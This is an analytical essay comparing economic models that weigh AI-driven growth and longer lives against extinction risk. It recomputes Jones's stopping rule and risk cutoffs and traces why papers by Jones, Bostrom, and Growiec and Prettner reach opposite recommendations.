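# Why published growth-versus-risk models of AI reach opposite recommendations

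## What the models decide and how to trace a verdict to an assumption

Growth-versus-risk models of artificial intelligence are formal models, mostly from economics, that weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the chance that it causes human extinction. The benefits are faster growth in consumption and, in some models, longer lives. A model's assumptions about the benefits and the danger determine its verdict, which may be to go ahead, wait, slow down, stop, or spend money on safety. Economists had studied the trade-off between growth and dangerous technology for some years before Jones (2023) applied it to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Other economists and philosophers have since added their own models.

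The models' verdicts differ widely. With one common utility function, Jones finds that a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting if AI carries a risk of 1% a year, but that AI should be shut down at once if the risk is 2% a year. In the simplest case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds launching worthwhile at any extinction risk below 97%. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner put the limit near one in 100,000 under the settings they consider realistic, and in one of their scenarios they would never build the technology. None of them measured the risk. Jones calls the two yearly figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer changes.

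### The comparison underneath

Suppose society can launch a powerful AI system now or never. With probability δ everyone dies at launch, and welfare from then on is zero. Otherwise people enjoy whatever AI brings. Launching is the better choice if

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

Rearranging gives the risk cutoff, the highest one-off probability of extinction at which launching still wins:

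risk cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

If welfare is 100 without AI, 125 with it, and 0 after extinction, launching AI at a 10% risk of extinction yields 112.5 on average, which is better than not launching. At a 30% risk it yields 87.5, which is worse. The cutoff is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. It depends only on the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it, so multiplying both by the size of the population does not change it. The cutoff also does not depend on the actual probability of extinction, so two people who put that probability at 5% and 50% can agree on the cutoff and still disagree about launching.

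Bostrom's simplest case measures welfare in years of life. The average person has 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Growiec and Prettner use the same inequality when the danger strikes at the moment AI takes over, as does Jones's second model. Jones's first model applies the reasoning at the margin, to whether one more period of AI-driven growth justifies one more period of danger.

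### Why great wealth can be worth little

To put consumption into the inequality, economists need a utility function. Most of these papers use CRRA utility (the letters stand for constant relative risk aversion), in which a single number, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. In Jones's version

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Death counts as zero. The constant ū makes life better than death, and its size reflects how much people value being alive.

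If today's consumption is 1 and today's utility is 6, the formula with γ = 2 becomes 7 − 1/c. A tenfold rise in consumption raises utility to 6.9, and another tenfold rise raises it to 6.99. Utility approaches 7 but never reaches it. With γ = 1, every tenfold rise adds 2.3, so utility grows without limit. The table below gives utility at several levels of consumption and, in brackets, the risk cutoff if AI causes a one-time, permanent rise to that level and doesn't change lifespans. Both are calculated from Jones's utility function, assuming no growth in the world without AI.

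| Consumption with AI (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.69 (10%) | 6.50 (8%) | 6.38 (6%) |
| 10 | 8.30 (28%) | 6.90 (13%) | 6.50 (8%) |
| 100 | 10.61 (43%) | 6.99 (14%) | 6.50 (8%) |
| Unlimited | Unlimited (100%) | 7.00 (14%) | 6.50 (8%) |

The three columns nearly agree when AI only doubles consumption. They differ when AI would bring enormous wealth, so disagreement over γ is mostly about how much enormous wealth improves welfare. The ceiling does not limit the gains from longer life. Doubling everyone's lifespan at today's consumption doubles welfare whatever γ is, so the cutoff is 50% in every column.

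### What a year of life is worth

The 6 in that example comes from the value of a statistical life, the figure that government agencies use to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. In the United States it is around $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) multiplies it by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000, the amount a person would pay to eliminate that risk. If 100 people each pay that much, they spend $10 million in total and save one life among them on average. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows whose it will be.

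Someone aged 40 might live another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones divides this by consumption of about $40,000 a person and gets roughly 6, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. The general formula is v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c). Dividing the utility of a year alive, u(c), by the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c), converts it into consumption, and dividing by c expresses it as a multiple of annual consumption. The spending paper uses consumption of $56,000 instead and gets about 4.5, so even a conventional input can vary between papers.

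The models also take the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from how people treat small risks to themselves, and extrapolate it to the death of everyone at once. Jones acknowledges that the calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would regard extinction as worse.

### Yearly hazards and one-off risks

A hazard rate is the probability of death or extinction per unit of time, given survival so far. Converting it to an ordinary probability requires knowing how long the exposure lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over twelve months. The chance of a catastrophe that year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11%. It is less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. By the same calculation, Jones's 1% a year over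 40 years gives a probability of about one in three. A one-off risk needs no conversion because people face it only once, at launch.

The source of the danger matters as much as its units. State risk accumulates for as long as society stays at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from the step to a new one. If a stage of development has a hazard of 1% a year, passing through it in 20 years carries an 18% chance of catastrophe, and passing through it in ten carries about 9.5%. If the danger lies instead in a single test with a 10% chance of killing everyone, speed makes no difference. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) bases its case for faster technological development on this difference. Under pure state risk, going faster shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. But it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether only if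 the hazard eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe eventually comes at any speed.

### Discounting, the baseline, and whose welfare counts

A discount rate gives future welfare less weight than present welfare. At 1% a year, welfare a century away counts for 37% of its full value, and at 3% it counts for 5%. This can have a large effect on a verdict. If we treat Bostrom's two lifespans as constant yearly death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and discount at 3%, the paper's middle rate, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18. The cutoff then drops from 97% to 44%. We calculated these figures from Bostrom's inputs, leaving everything else unchanged.

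The baseline is what a model assumes will happen to growth, mortality and extinction risk without AI. With γ = 2, the table above gives a cutoff of 14% for unlimited consumption because it assumes no growth without AI. Jones assumes the economy would grow at 2% a year without AI, which lowers the cutoff to 7%. Danger in the baseline raises the cutoff if AI would remove that danger. In the example with 100 and 125, say there is also a 10% chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. If AI would remove this danger, only welfare without AI falls, to 90, and the cutoff rises from 20% to 28%. If AI would leave it in place, both totals fall by a tenth and the cutoff stays at 20%. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that much of this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, even though risky technologies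 may already exist.

A model's verdict also depends on whose interests it counts. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the other for later work. Suppose AI would double the lives of everyone now alive, and that 1,000 future lives of today's length would follow for each of them. Counting only present people, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 50%. Counting everyone, and supposing that later generations gain nothing from AI, welfare per present person rises from 1,001 to 1,002 lifetimes and the cutoff falls to 0.1%. If later generations also live twice as long, the cutoff returns to 50%, as Jones shows with a similar example. Counting future people therefore makes a model cautious only if it also assumes that they have much to lose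 from extinction and little to gain from AI.

### Different questions

Some of these papers ask questions other than whether to launch. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask how fast a regulator should let a firm scale up a technology that may turn out harmful and cannot be withdrawn. They sort earlier models by how society learns about the harm. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model, it learns by waiting, and in Joshua Gans's, it learns by using the technology. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly danger and the length of the delay without knowing how productive safety research is. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study what competing firms will do, which may not be what anyone would recommend.

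| Model | Question | Form of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma*, first model | How long to run AI | A hazard for each period of use |
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma*, second model | Whether to launch | One-off |
| Bostrom, simplest case | Whether to launch | One-off |
| Bostrom, timing models | When to launch | One-off, falling as safety work proceeds; ordinary deaths continue meanwhile |
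| Growiec and Prettner | Whether to build, and what safety is worth | At takeover, at a later date, or rising with consumption |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | How fast to grow | Mainly state risk |
| Jones, spending paper | How much to spend on safety | One-off, reduced by spending |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | How fast to scale up while learning | Unknown, possibly harmful technology |
| Gan | Whether a danger ceiling and a deadline can both hold | State and transition risk |
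| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | What rival firms will do | Depends on how firms trade speed against safety |

Several apparent contradictions disappear once we see that the models address different questions. In Jones's launch model, developing AI can be worthwhile at a 1% risk, while in the spending model it is optimal to spend more than 1% of GDP a year to reduce that same risk. These results are compatible because a gamble can be worth taking and still be worth making safer. Jones describes the spending paper as taking the development of AI as given. Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing launching today with never launching. It leaves open whether launching in five years would be better than either, and the timing models often favour some delay. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms in a large enough market race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching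 it has negative expected value for them. This is a prediction of a failure, so a planner's model that recommends stopping could be right about the same world.

### Auditing a verdict

One disagreement remains after this sorting. Jones's second model and Growiec and Prettner's case of immediate extinction are both about whether to launch, and both use CRRA utility with γ = 2 and a danger that occurs only once, at the start. Yet Jones gets a cutoff of 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner get 0.00115%. This gap is a good test of how to trace a verdict to its source.

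The first step in tracing a verdict to an assumption is to write down the choice and the baseline. Jones compares growth of 10% a year with AI to 2% without it, and combines time preference, births and mortality into an effective discount rate of 2%. Growiec and Prettner compare 30% growth to 1.75%, discount at 3%, and assume no extinction risk without AI. Their growth assumptions can't explain why they accept far less risk than Jones, because they assume far more growth from AI. The most common mistake at this stage is to mix units. In one of Jones's models, a 2% risk is enough to reject AI, while in the other, with almost the same utility function, a 35% risk is acceptable. These figures aren't directly comparable because the 2% risk recurs with every year of use, while the 35% risk is taken only once.

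The next step is to reproduce a published number. In Jones's model, utility is a constant 7 minus a shortfall that shrinks as the economy grows. Discounted over all future years, utility is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it, and 1 − 325/341.7 is 4.9%. In Growiec and Prettner's model, utility is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Their formula yields 0.00115% only if consumption starts at about 47,000 times subsistence. One match can be a coincidence, so it helps to check another cell of the table. The same 47,000 also gives their cutoff of 45% for log utility.

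With γ = 2, their utility function makes a year of life worth c − 1 years' consumption. At that starting point, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, whereas Jones uses 6.

A switching value shows whether such a difference matters. If the one-off risk is fixed at 1% and only the value of a year of life varies from Growiec and Prettner's inputs, the verdict flips at about 53 years' consumption, calculated from their formula. The verdict is to launch AI if the value is lower and not to launch if it is higher, and the two papers' values fall on opposite sides. The switching value depends on the other inputs. If AI brings growth of 5% instead of 30%, it falls to about 25 years' consumption.

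The substitution test puts one paper's input into the other paper's model. Jones values a year of life at 6 years' consumption, while Growiec and Prettner's model values it at about 47,000. Using Jones's value raises Growiec and Prettner's cutoff from 0.00115% to 7.8%, and using theirs lowers Jones's from 4.9% to 0.0007%. Running the swap in both directions guards against a result that depends on a quirk of one model. However, changing one input can also change another. When Growiec and Prettner move from γ = 1 to γ = 2, the value of a year of life in their model rises from about 11 years' consumption to about 47,000, and the cutoff falls from 45% to 0.00115%. Jones avoids this by resetting ū for each γ so that the value of a year of life stays at 6. With the same adjustment in Growiec and Prettner's model, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 2 lowers the cutoff from 59% to 7.8%, which still leaves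 a risk of several percent acceptable.

The last step is to attribute the verdict to an assumption, which takes some judgement because the inputs interact. Growiec and Prettner stress how sensitive their results are to risk aversion, and they are right that setting γ = 1 would raise the cutoff above thousandths of a percent. A lower value of life would also raise it, because a cutoff that close to zero requires both a ceiling on utility and an immense value of life. But γ is 2 in both papers, so it cannot explain why they differ, whereas the value of life can. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a year of life is worth 47,000 years' consumption, or about $1.9 billion at Jones's consumption figure of $40,000 a person. The value of a statistical life implies $250,000. Unless someone can defend the larger figure, the demand for near-perfect safety depends on how the model scales consumption, and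 γ = 2 with a conventional value of life supports a cutoff nearer 8%.

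## Jones's first model: how utility and the annual hazard set the answer

The best-known result in this literature, that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking, comes from the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones circulated the paper in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The model reduces to a single condition for when to switch AI off, so readers can recompute its results with a calculator and see which inputs they depend on.

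### The stopping rule

Society chooses T, the number of years to run AI. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a constant hazard δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Society then switches AI off, the danger ends, and the survivors consume c every year from then on. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

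e^(−δT) × N × u(c) ÷ ρ.

Now consider running AI for one more year. The cost is a chance δ of losing everything, or δ × u(c) per person for each future year. The benefit is that consumption is higher by a fraction g in each of those years, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The extra year is worth having as long as the benefit exceeds the cost:

g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) leaves g/δ on the left and v(c), the value of a year of life, on the right. So AI should run until

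v(c) = g/δ.

With 10% growth and a 1% annual hazard, the ratio of growth to hazard, g/δ, is 10, so AI runs until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, and this value rises as people get richer because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further consumption. At today's value, the hazard has to be below a sixth of the growth rate to be acceptable, whereas any hazard below the growth rate would be acceptable if a year of life were worth only one year of consumption.

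Population (N) and the discount rate (ρ) don't appear in the rule because they scale the gain and the loss equally. Everyone shares in both, and both last forever. The same point appears in a summary of Jones's 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series. As a result, two people who disagree about how much the distant future matters will still agree on when to switch off AI, if they accept the rest of the model.

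### The published results

If today's average US consumption is set to 1 and v is 6 at that level, ū is 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. With these values, setting v(c) equal to 10 reproduces Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% hazard.

| γ | v(c) | Consumption when AI stops | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
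| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, log c has to rise by 4 for v to reach 10, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, US GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Growing 55-fold takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, which has to grow by only 57% for v to reach 10.

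If the hazard is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. That is already below 6, so AI should stop at once in all three rows.

The 33% is the cumulative risk society has run by the time another year of AI stops being worthwhile. The same 55-fold rise in consumption would justify a higher risk if it were offered as a single gamble. Utility rises from 6 to 10 over the 40 years, so the cutoff for that gamble would be 1 − 6/10, or 40%. In slides from August 2025, Jones presents the 33% as a one-time risk, which obscures this difference.

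The last 20 years of AI also add little. Expected utility is 6 without AI, 6.55 if we stop after 20 years, and 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 after 40 years. Stopping at 20 years therefore gives nearly four-fifths of the gain, with a total risk of 18% instead of 33%. So the model's case for continuing to 40 years is quite weak, even if we accept log utility and every other input.

### Between 1% and 2%

Jones reports results for only two hazards. With log utility, the total extinction risk is 33% at one and zero at the other, so the result seems to change abruptly. Under the rule, the switch falls between them, and AI is worth starting only if δ is below g/v, which is 10%/6, or 1.67% a year. For hazards below that, Jones's formulas give the following years of use, with total extinction risk in brackets.

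| Annual hazard | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years (61%) | 27 years (2.6%) | 14 years (1.4%) |
| 0.5% | 140 years (50%) | 11 years (5.3%) | 5.7 years (2.8%) |
| 1% | 40 years (33%) | 4.5 years (4.4%) | 2.4 years (2.4%) |
| 1.25% | 20 years (22%) | 2.5 years (3.1%) | 1.3 years (1.7%) |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years (9.5%) | 0.9 years (1.4%) | 0.5 years (0.7%) |
| 1.67% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

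With log utility, the time AI runs falls steeply as the annual hazard rises, but not all at once. Raising the hazard from 1% to 1.25% halves that time, and raising it to 1.5% leaves only a sixth of the time at 1%.

At the top of the log column, a safer AI leads to a higher total risk, because society keeps it running for much longer. The hazard accumulated by the stopping date is 1 − 6δ/g, which approaches 1 as δ approaches zero, so the total risk approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The model therefore recommends running an AI that is almost perfectly safe in any given year for so long that it would more likely than not kill everyone. Reaching that level of risk takes centuries of 10% growth. Consumption becomes immense, but with log utility further growth still adds substantially to welfare. With γ = 2 the total risk never exceeds 5.4%, whatever the annual hazard, and with γ = 3 it never exceeds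 2.9%.

Growth matters as much as the annual hazard. At a 1% hazard, halving growth to 5% lowers g/δ from 10 to 5, which stops AI just as doubling the hazard does. The answer switches at 6% annual growth if the hazard is 1%, and at 12% if the hazard is 2%. Doubling both growth and the hazard leaves final consumption and total risk unchanged but halves the time taken to reach them.

### What curvature decides

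Jones stresses the contrast between γ = 1 (log utility) and γ = 2, but in his model people with either value would make the same decision about whether to start using AI. That decision depends on whether g/δ exceeds v at today's consumption, which Jones sets to 6 for every γ. Curvature affects how long AI runs, because v rises faster with consumption when people are more risk-averse. A 1% rise in consumption from today's level adds about 0.01 to v with log utility, 0.07 with γ = 2 and 0.13 with γ = 3. At a 1.5% hazard, even someone with γ = 3 would use AI for about six months, while at 1.7% someone with log utility would not start.

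This result fails when γ is below 1, a case Jones leaves aside. In that case v falls as people get richer, so a gamble that looks bad today can look good after enough growth. Take γ = 0.5, a 2% hazard and 10% growth, with v still at 6 today. Expected welfare falls over about the first six years of running AI, then rises without limit. The best policy is therefore to run AI forever, even though extinction becomes certain in the long run. With the same hazard and growth, the best policy in all three of Jones's rows is to stop at once.

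The result is also limited to people whose v is 6. People who consume more or less than the average American have a different v, by an amount that depends on γ.

### Is a year of life worth six years' consumption?

Since v decides whether AI starts at all, its value of 6 needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. Jones's inputs give exactly 6.25, and rounding that down to 6 lengthens the time AI runs under log utility from 37.5 years to 40.

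The ratio's dollar inputs, $10 million for a life and $40,000 of consumption, are out of date, but updating both changes it little. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $10.2 million in 2017 and $14.2 million in 2025. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* gives $40,662 and $61,285 for the same years. Over 40 years of remaining life, a year of life is therefore worth 6.3 times annual consumption for 2017 and 5.8 times for 2025. The ratio changes more when the inputs come from different years. Jones gets about 4.5 in the spending paper by pairing the old $10 million with 2023 consumption. That value raises the switching hazard to 2.2%, which is enough to reverse one of the first paper's two main conclusions. At a 2% hazard, the best choice under log utility would then be about five years of AI, at a total risk of nearly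 10%.

Jones's division by 40 years of remaining life is a bigger problem because it gives a year of life four decades away the same value as this year, whereas government practice discounts later years. In *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), the US Department of Health and Human Services values a statistical life at $14.1 million and puts remaining life expectancy at age 40 at 40.7 years. Discounted at 3%, those years count as 23.1 years, so each one is worth $611,000, or about ten times annual consumption.

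At a v of 10, the switching hazard is 1%, the same hazard used for the one-in-three result. The 40 years shrink to about four months.

| Source of the value of a year of life | v | Hazard above which AI never starts | Log utility at a 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, original inputs | 6 | 1.67% | 40 years (33%) |
| DOT, 2025, undiscounted | 5.8 | 1.7% | 42 years (34%) |
| Jones, spending paper | 4.5 | 2.2% | 55 years (42%) |
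| Kearsley, low estimate, 3% | 4.7 | 2.2% | 53 years (41%) |
| Kearsley, central estimate, 3% | 10 | 1.0% | 4 months (0.3%) |
| Kearsley, high estimate, 3% | 15 | 0.7% | 0 |

(All of the v figures after the first are calculated from the sources' dollar values, using 2025 consumption for the DOT and Kearsley rows.)

The discount rate drops out of Jones's rule but still affects the answer through v. The more people discount their own future, the fewer effective years they gain when they pay to avoid a risk of death, and the more each year must be worth to them. The right rate is debatable. The 3% rate is a convention for regulatory analysis, while Jones's second model uses an effective rate of time preference of 1%. Discounting Kearsley's 40.7 years at 1%, and treating them as certain, gives a v of about 6.9 and a switching hazard of 1.45%. Log utility at a 1% hazard would then mean 31 years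 of AI and a 27% risk. This is close to the published result, which therefore roughly holds with 1% discounting but not with 3%.

### Rich and poor

Jones argues that poor people would accept more danger from AI than rich people, because they value extra consumption more and have a lower v. The formulas confirm this and show that much depends on γ.

| Consumption (US average = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
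|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | v = 5.3, limit 1.9% | v = 2.5, limit 4.0% | v = 1.1, limit 8.9% |
| 1 | v = 6, limit 1.7% | v = 6, limit 1.7% | v = 6, limit 1.7% |
| 2 | v = 6.7, limit 1.5% | v = 13, limit 0.8% | v = 26, limit 0.4% |

(The limit is the hazard above which AI is not worth starting, at 10% growth.)

Curvature now affects whether AI starts, and higher curvature makes people with below-average consumption more willing to start it. At a 2% hazard, someone on half the average consumption refuses AI with log utility but accepts it with γ = 2, and would run it for more than five years. Jones says that very risk-averse people would be less willing to gamble, but in this model that holds only for people above the average.

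*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where Jones is a senior fellow, quotes him as saying that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. In his model, log utility would make them more tolerant, but great wealth would make them less so. With log utility and a 1% annual hazard, AI should stop once consumption reaches 55 times today's average, or about $2.2 million a year on Jones's figures, so an entrepreneur who already consumes more than that wouldn't start it.

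With γ = 2 or γ = 3, the utility function doesn't work at low levels of consumption. With γ = 2, utility is negative below a seventh of average US consumption, about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures, so life below that level counts as worse than death. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Jones notes that US living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so neither formula can describe what people in those countries would choose. The log formula can, and it gives them a v of about 2 and a limit of 4.8%.

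Studies have also estimated how the value of life changes with income. CRRA utility implies that a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v per cent, which for the average American is 1.17% with log utility and 2.17% with γ = 2. The meta-analysis *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* estimates that a 1% rise in income raises the value of life by 0.5% to 0.7% within the United States and by just above 1% in other countries. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* reports 1.1% from a model that controls for the year of each study and 1.4% from one that compares each country with itself, though the 1.4% estimate is not statistically significant.

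These figures measure income rather than consumption, and direct studies from poor countries are scarce. Still, they fit γ = 2 poorly and weaken the claim that poor people should accept more danger. If the value of life rises in proportion to income, v is the same for everyone and poor people have no special reason to accept more. If it rises more slowly, as it seems to within the United States, v is higher for poorer Americans, and they should accept less. Economists have other reasons for choosing γ above 1, but in this model one parameter sets both how fast extra consumption loses its value and how fast the value of life rises with income. The evidence on how the value of life rises with income best fits log utility, the column with the highest risks.

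### Growth and the hazard

Jones describes the 10% growth rate as giving AI the benefit of the doubt. US growth has averaged about 2% for 150 years. In the kind of growth model Jones has in mind, where researchers produce the ideas that drive growth, reaching 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

Jones's more recent work points to a much slower start. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI gradually automates both production and research. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year in every scenario, but after 20 years output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, because the tasks that people still perform improve slowly and limit total output. That 4% amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. If AI adds only that much, the switching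 hazard at a v of 6 is about 0.03% a year, or one in 3,000. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks had been automated in the past, and their calibration assumes that AI will behave like earlier automation. But the gap between 10% and 0.2% growth is far larger than any plausible error in v.

The hazard has no comparable calibration, since Jones's 1% and 2% are only illustrations. Expert opinion doesn't settle it, because experts estimate the total risk and the model uses an annual rate. In the spending paper, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is a hazard of 0.53% a year, well inside the range where the model recommends running AI. Spread over five years, the same risk is 2.1%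 a year, and the model recommends never starting. The recommendation changes at a little over six years. Two people who agree that AI carries a 10% risk could therefore get opposite recommendations from this model if they disagree about how long the danger lasts.

### What the simplifications do

In the model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of the paper, Houlden (2024) compares this to rolling a die and then, if everyone survives, moving straight to the higher level of consumption. This assumption doesn't affect the rule, though it looks like the least realistic part of the model. If growth and danger are spread over the T years instead, and consumption stays flat once AI is off, the rule is still v(c) = g/δ, and the discount rate still drops out. This is because the choice at any date is between stopping and running AI for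 one more year, and whatever happened before that date is the same either way.

Jones's model assumes a constant annual hazard, but the hazard's trend can matter more than its starting level. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and doubles every ten years as AI becomes more capable. With log utility, AI then runs for about 6 years, instead of the 40 years under a constant hazard, at a total risk of 7%. If the hazard halves every ten years, AI runs forever, at a total risk of 13%. These results come from applying Jones's rule with a changing δ.

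Houlden also considers an AI that raises population growth. For a utilitarian planner, each percentage point of extra population growth cancels a point of hazard, because both change the expected number of people alive. An extra half point of growth would turn a 2% hazard into an effective 1.5%, which is low enough for the planner to start using AI. Longer lives work in much the same way in Jones's second model.

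The model assumes that when society turns AI off, the danger disappears and the wealth remains. The paper describes this assumption only briefly, but the case for stopping depends on it. If the danger persisted after shutdown, because the systems or the knowledge of how to build them had spread, stopping would give up growth without reducing the risk, and there would be no reason to stop in the model.

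The model also assumes that consumption stays constant whenever AI is off, so all future growth comes from AI. Houlden finds that allowing for 2% growth without AI shortens the time AI should run, in one case to zero.

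## Jones's second model: faster growth compared with longer lives

In Jones's first model, all growth comes from AI, and AI does not improve health. The second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* drops both assumptions. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and at 10% with it, and AI may also lower the death rate. Society chooses once whether to use AI permanently or never use it. If it uses AI, everyone dies at launch with probability δ, and AI poses no danger after that.

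This model's result is a risk cutoff, so it doesn't need an assumed annual hazard. With γ = 2, the cutoff is 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate.

### The cutoff formula

Welfare in this model is the utility of everyone alive, added up over all future years and discounted at a rate ρ. Population grows through births at a rate b and shrinks through deaths at a rate m, so the effective discount rate is r = ρ − b + m. A higher death rate raises r because fewer people will be alive to benefit in future years, and a higher birth rate lowers it because more people will be.

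With γ above 1 and today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person alive today is

U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1)g)].

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone enjoyed the highest possible utility, ū, from the first day. The second is the shortfall from that maximum, which is smaller when consumption grows faster. As in the first model, ū is v + 1/(γ − 1), or 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

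Writing 0 for the world without AI and 1 for the world with it, Jones's formula for the risk cutoff, δ*, is

1 − δ* = {ū/r₀ − 1/[(γ − 1)(r₀ + (γ − 1)g₀)]} ÷ {ū/r₁ − 1/[(γ − 1)(r₁ + (γ − 1)g₁)]}.

Jones sets both ρ − b and the death rate to 1%, so life expectancy is 100 years and r is 2%. For γ = 2, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with 10% growth, which gives the 4.9% cutoff calculated earlier.

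### The published cutoffs

Jones calculates the cutoff for two kinds of growth, both with the death rate staying at 1% and with it falling to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. In the more extreme kind, a singularity, consumption becomes infinite at launch.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
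| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The top row uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility, because the formula can't be applied to log utility directly. The approximation makes little difference at 10% growth, where true log utility gives a cutoff of 36%, but it matters more for infinite consumption. With γ = 1.01, utility is 6 today and can't rise above 106, and the 93.4% cutoff depends on that ceiling. Moving γ to 1.001 raises the cutoff to 99.3%. With log utility it is 100%, so any chance of survival would justify the launch. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1.

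Jones also says that the 35% cutoff confirms the first model's one-in-three result. The two numbers are close mainly because of the discount rate used. Only the second model's answer depends on discounting. With log utility and 10% growth, its cutoff is 50% at a discount rate of 1% and 24% at 4%.

### Growth and longevity taken separately

The published table has no case in which people live longer but growth is no faster. Jones's formula gives the cutoff for that case and for other growth rates. These are the cutoffs for γ = 2.

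| Growth with AI | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no gain) | 0% | 25.8% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 28.0% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 29.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 30.4% |

Nearly all of the 29% comes from longer lives. An AI that halved the death rate and added nothing to growth would justify a risk of 25.8%, more than three times what infinite consumption would justify.

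Without AI, welfare is already 325 out of a possible 350, so faster growth can add at most 25. Halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the maximum from 350 to 467.

In a 2024 SIEPR article, Jones says that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity". This is a little strong even with γ = 2, where 10% growth recovers two-thirds of the missing 25. It is further off with near-log utility, where the cutoffs are 35% for 10% growth and 93% for a singularity.

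Jones explains the difference by saying that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) says, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." A person's chance of surviving T years under an extinction hazard δ and an ordinary death rate m is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two matters. If AI adds half a percentage point to the hazard and takes half a point off the death rate, everyone has the same chance of surviving as before and also gains from any extra growth.

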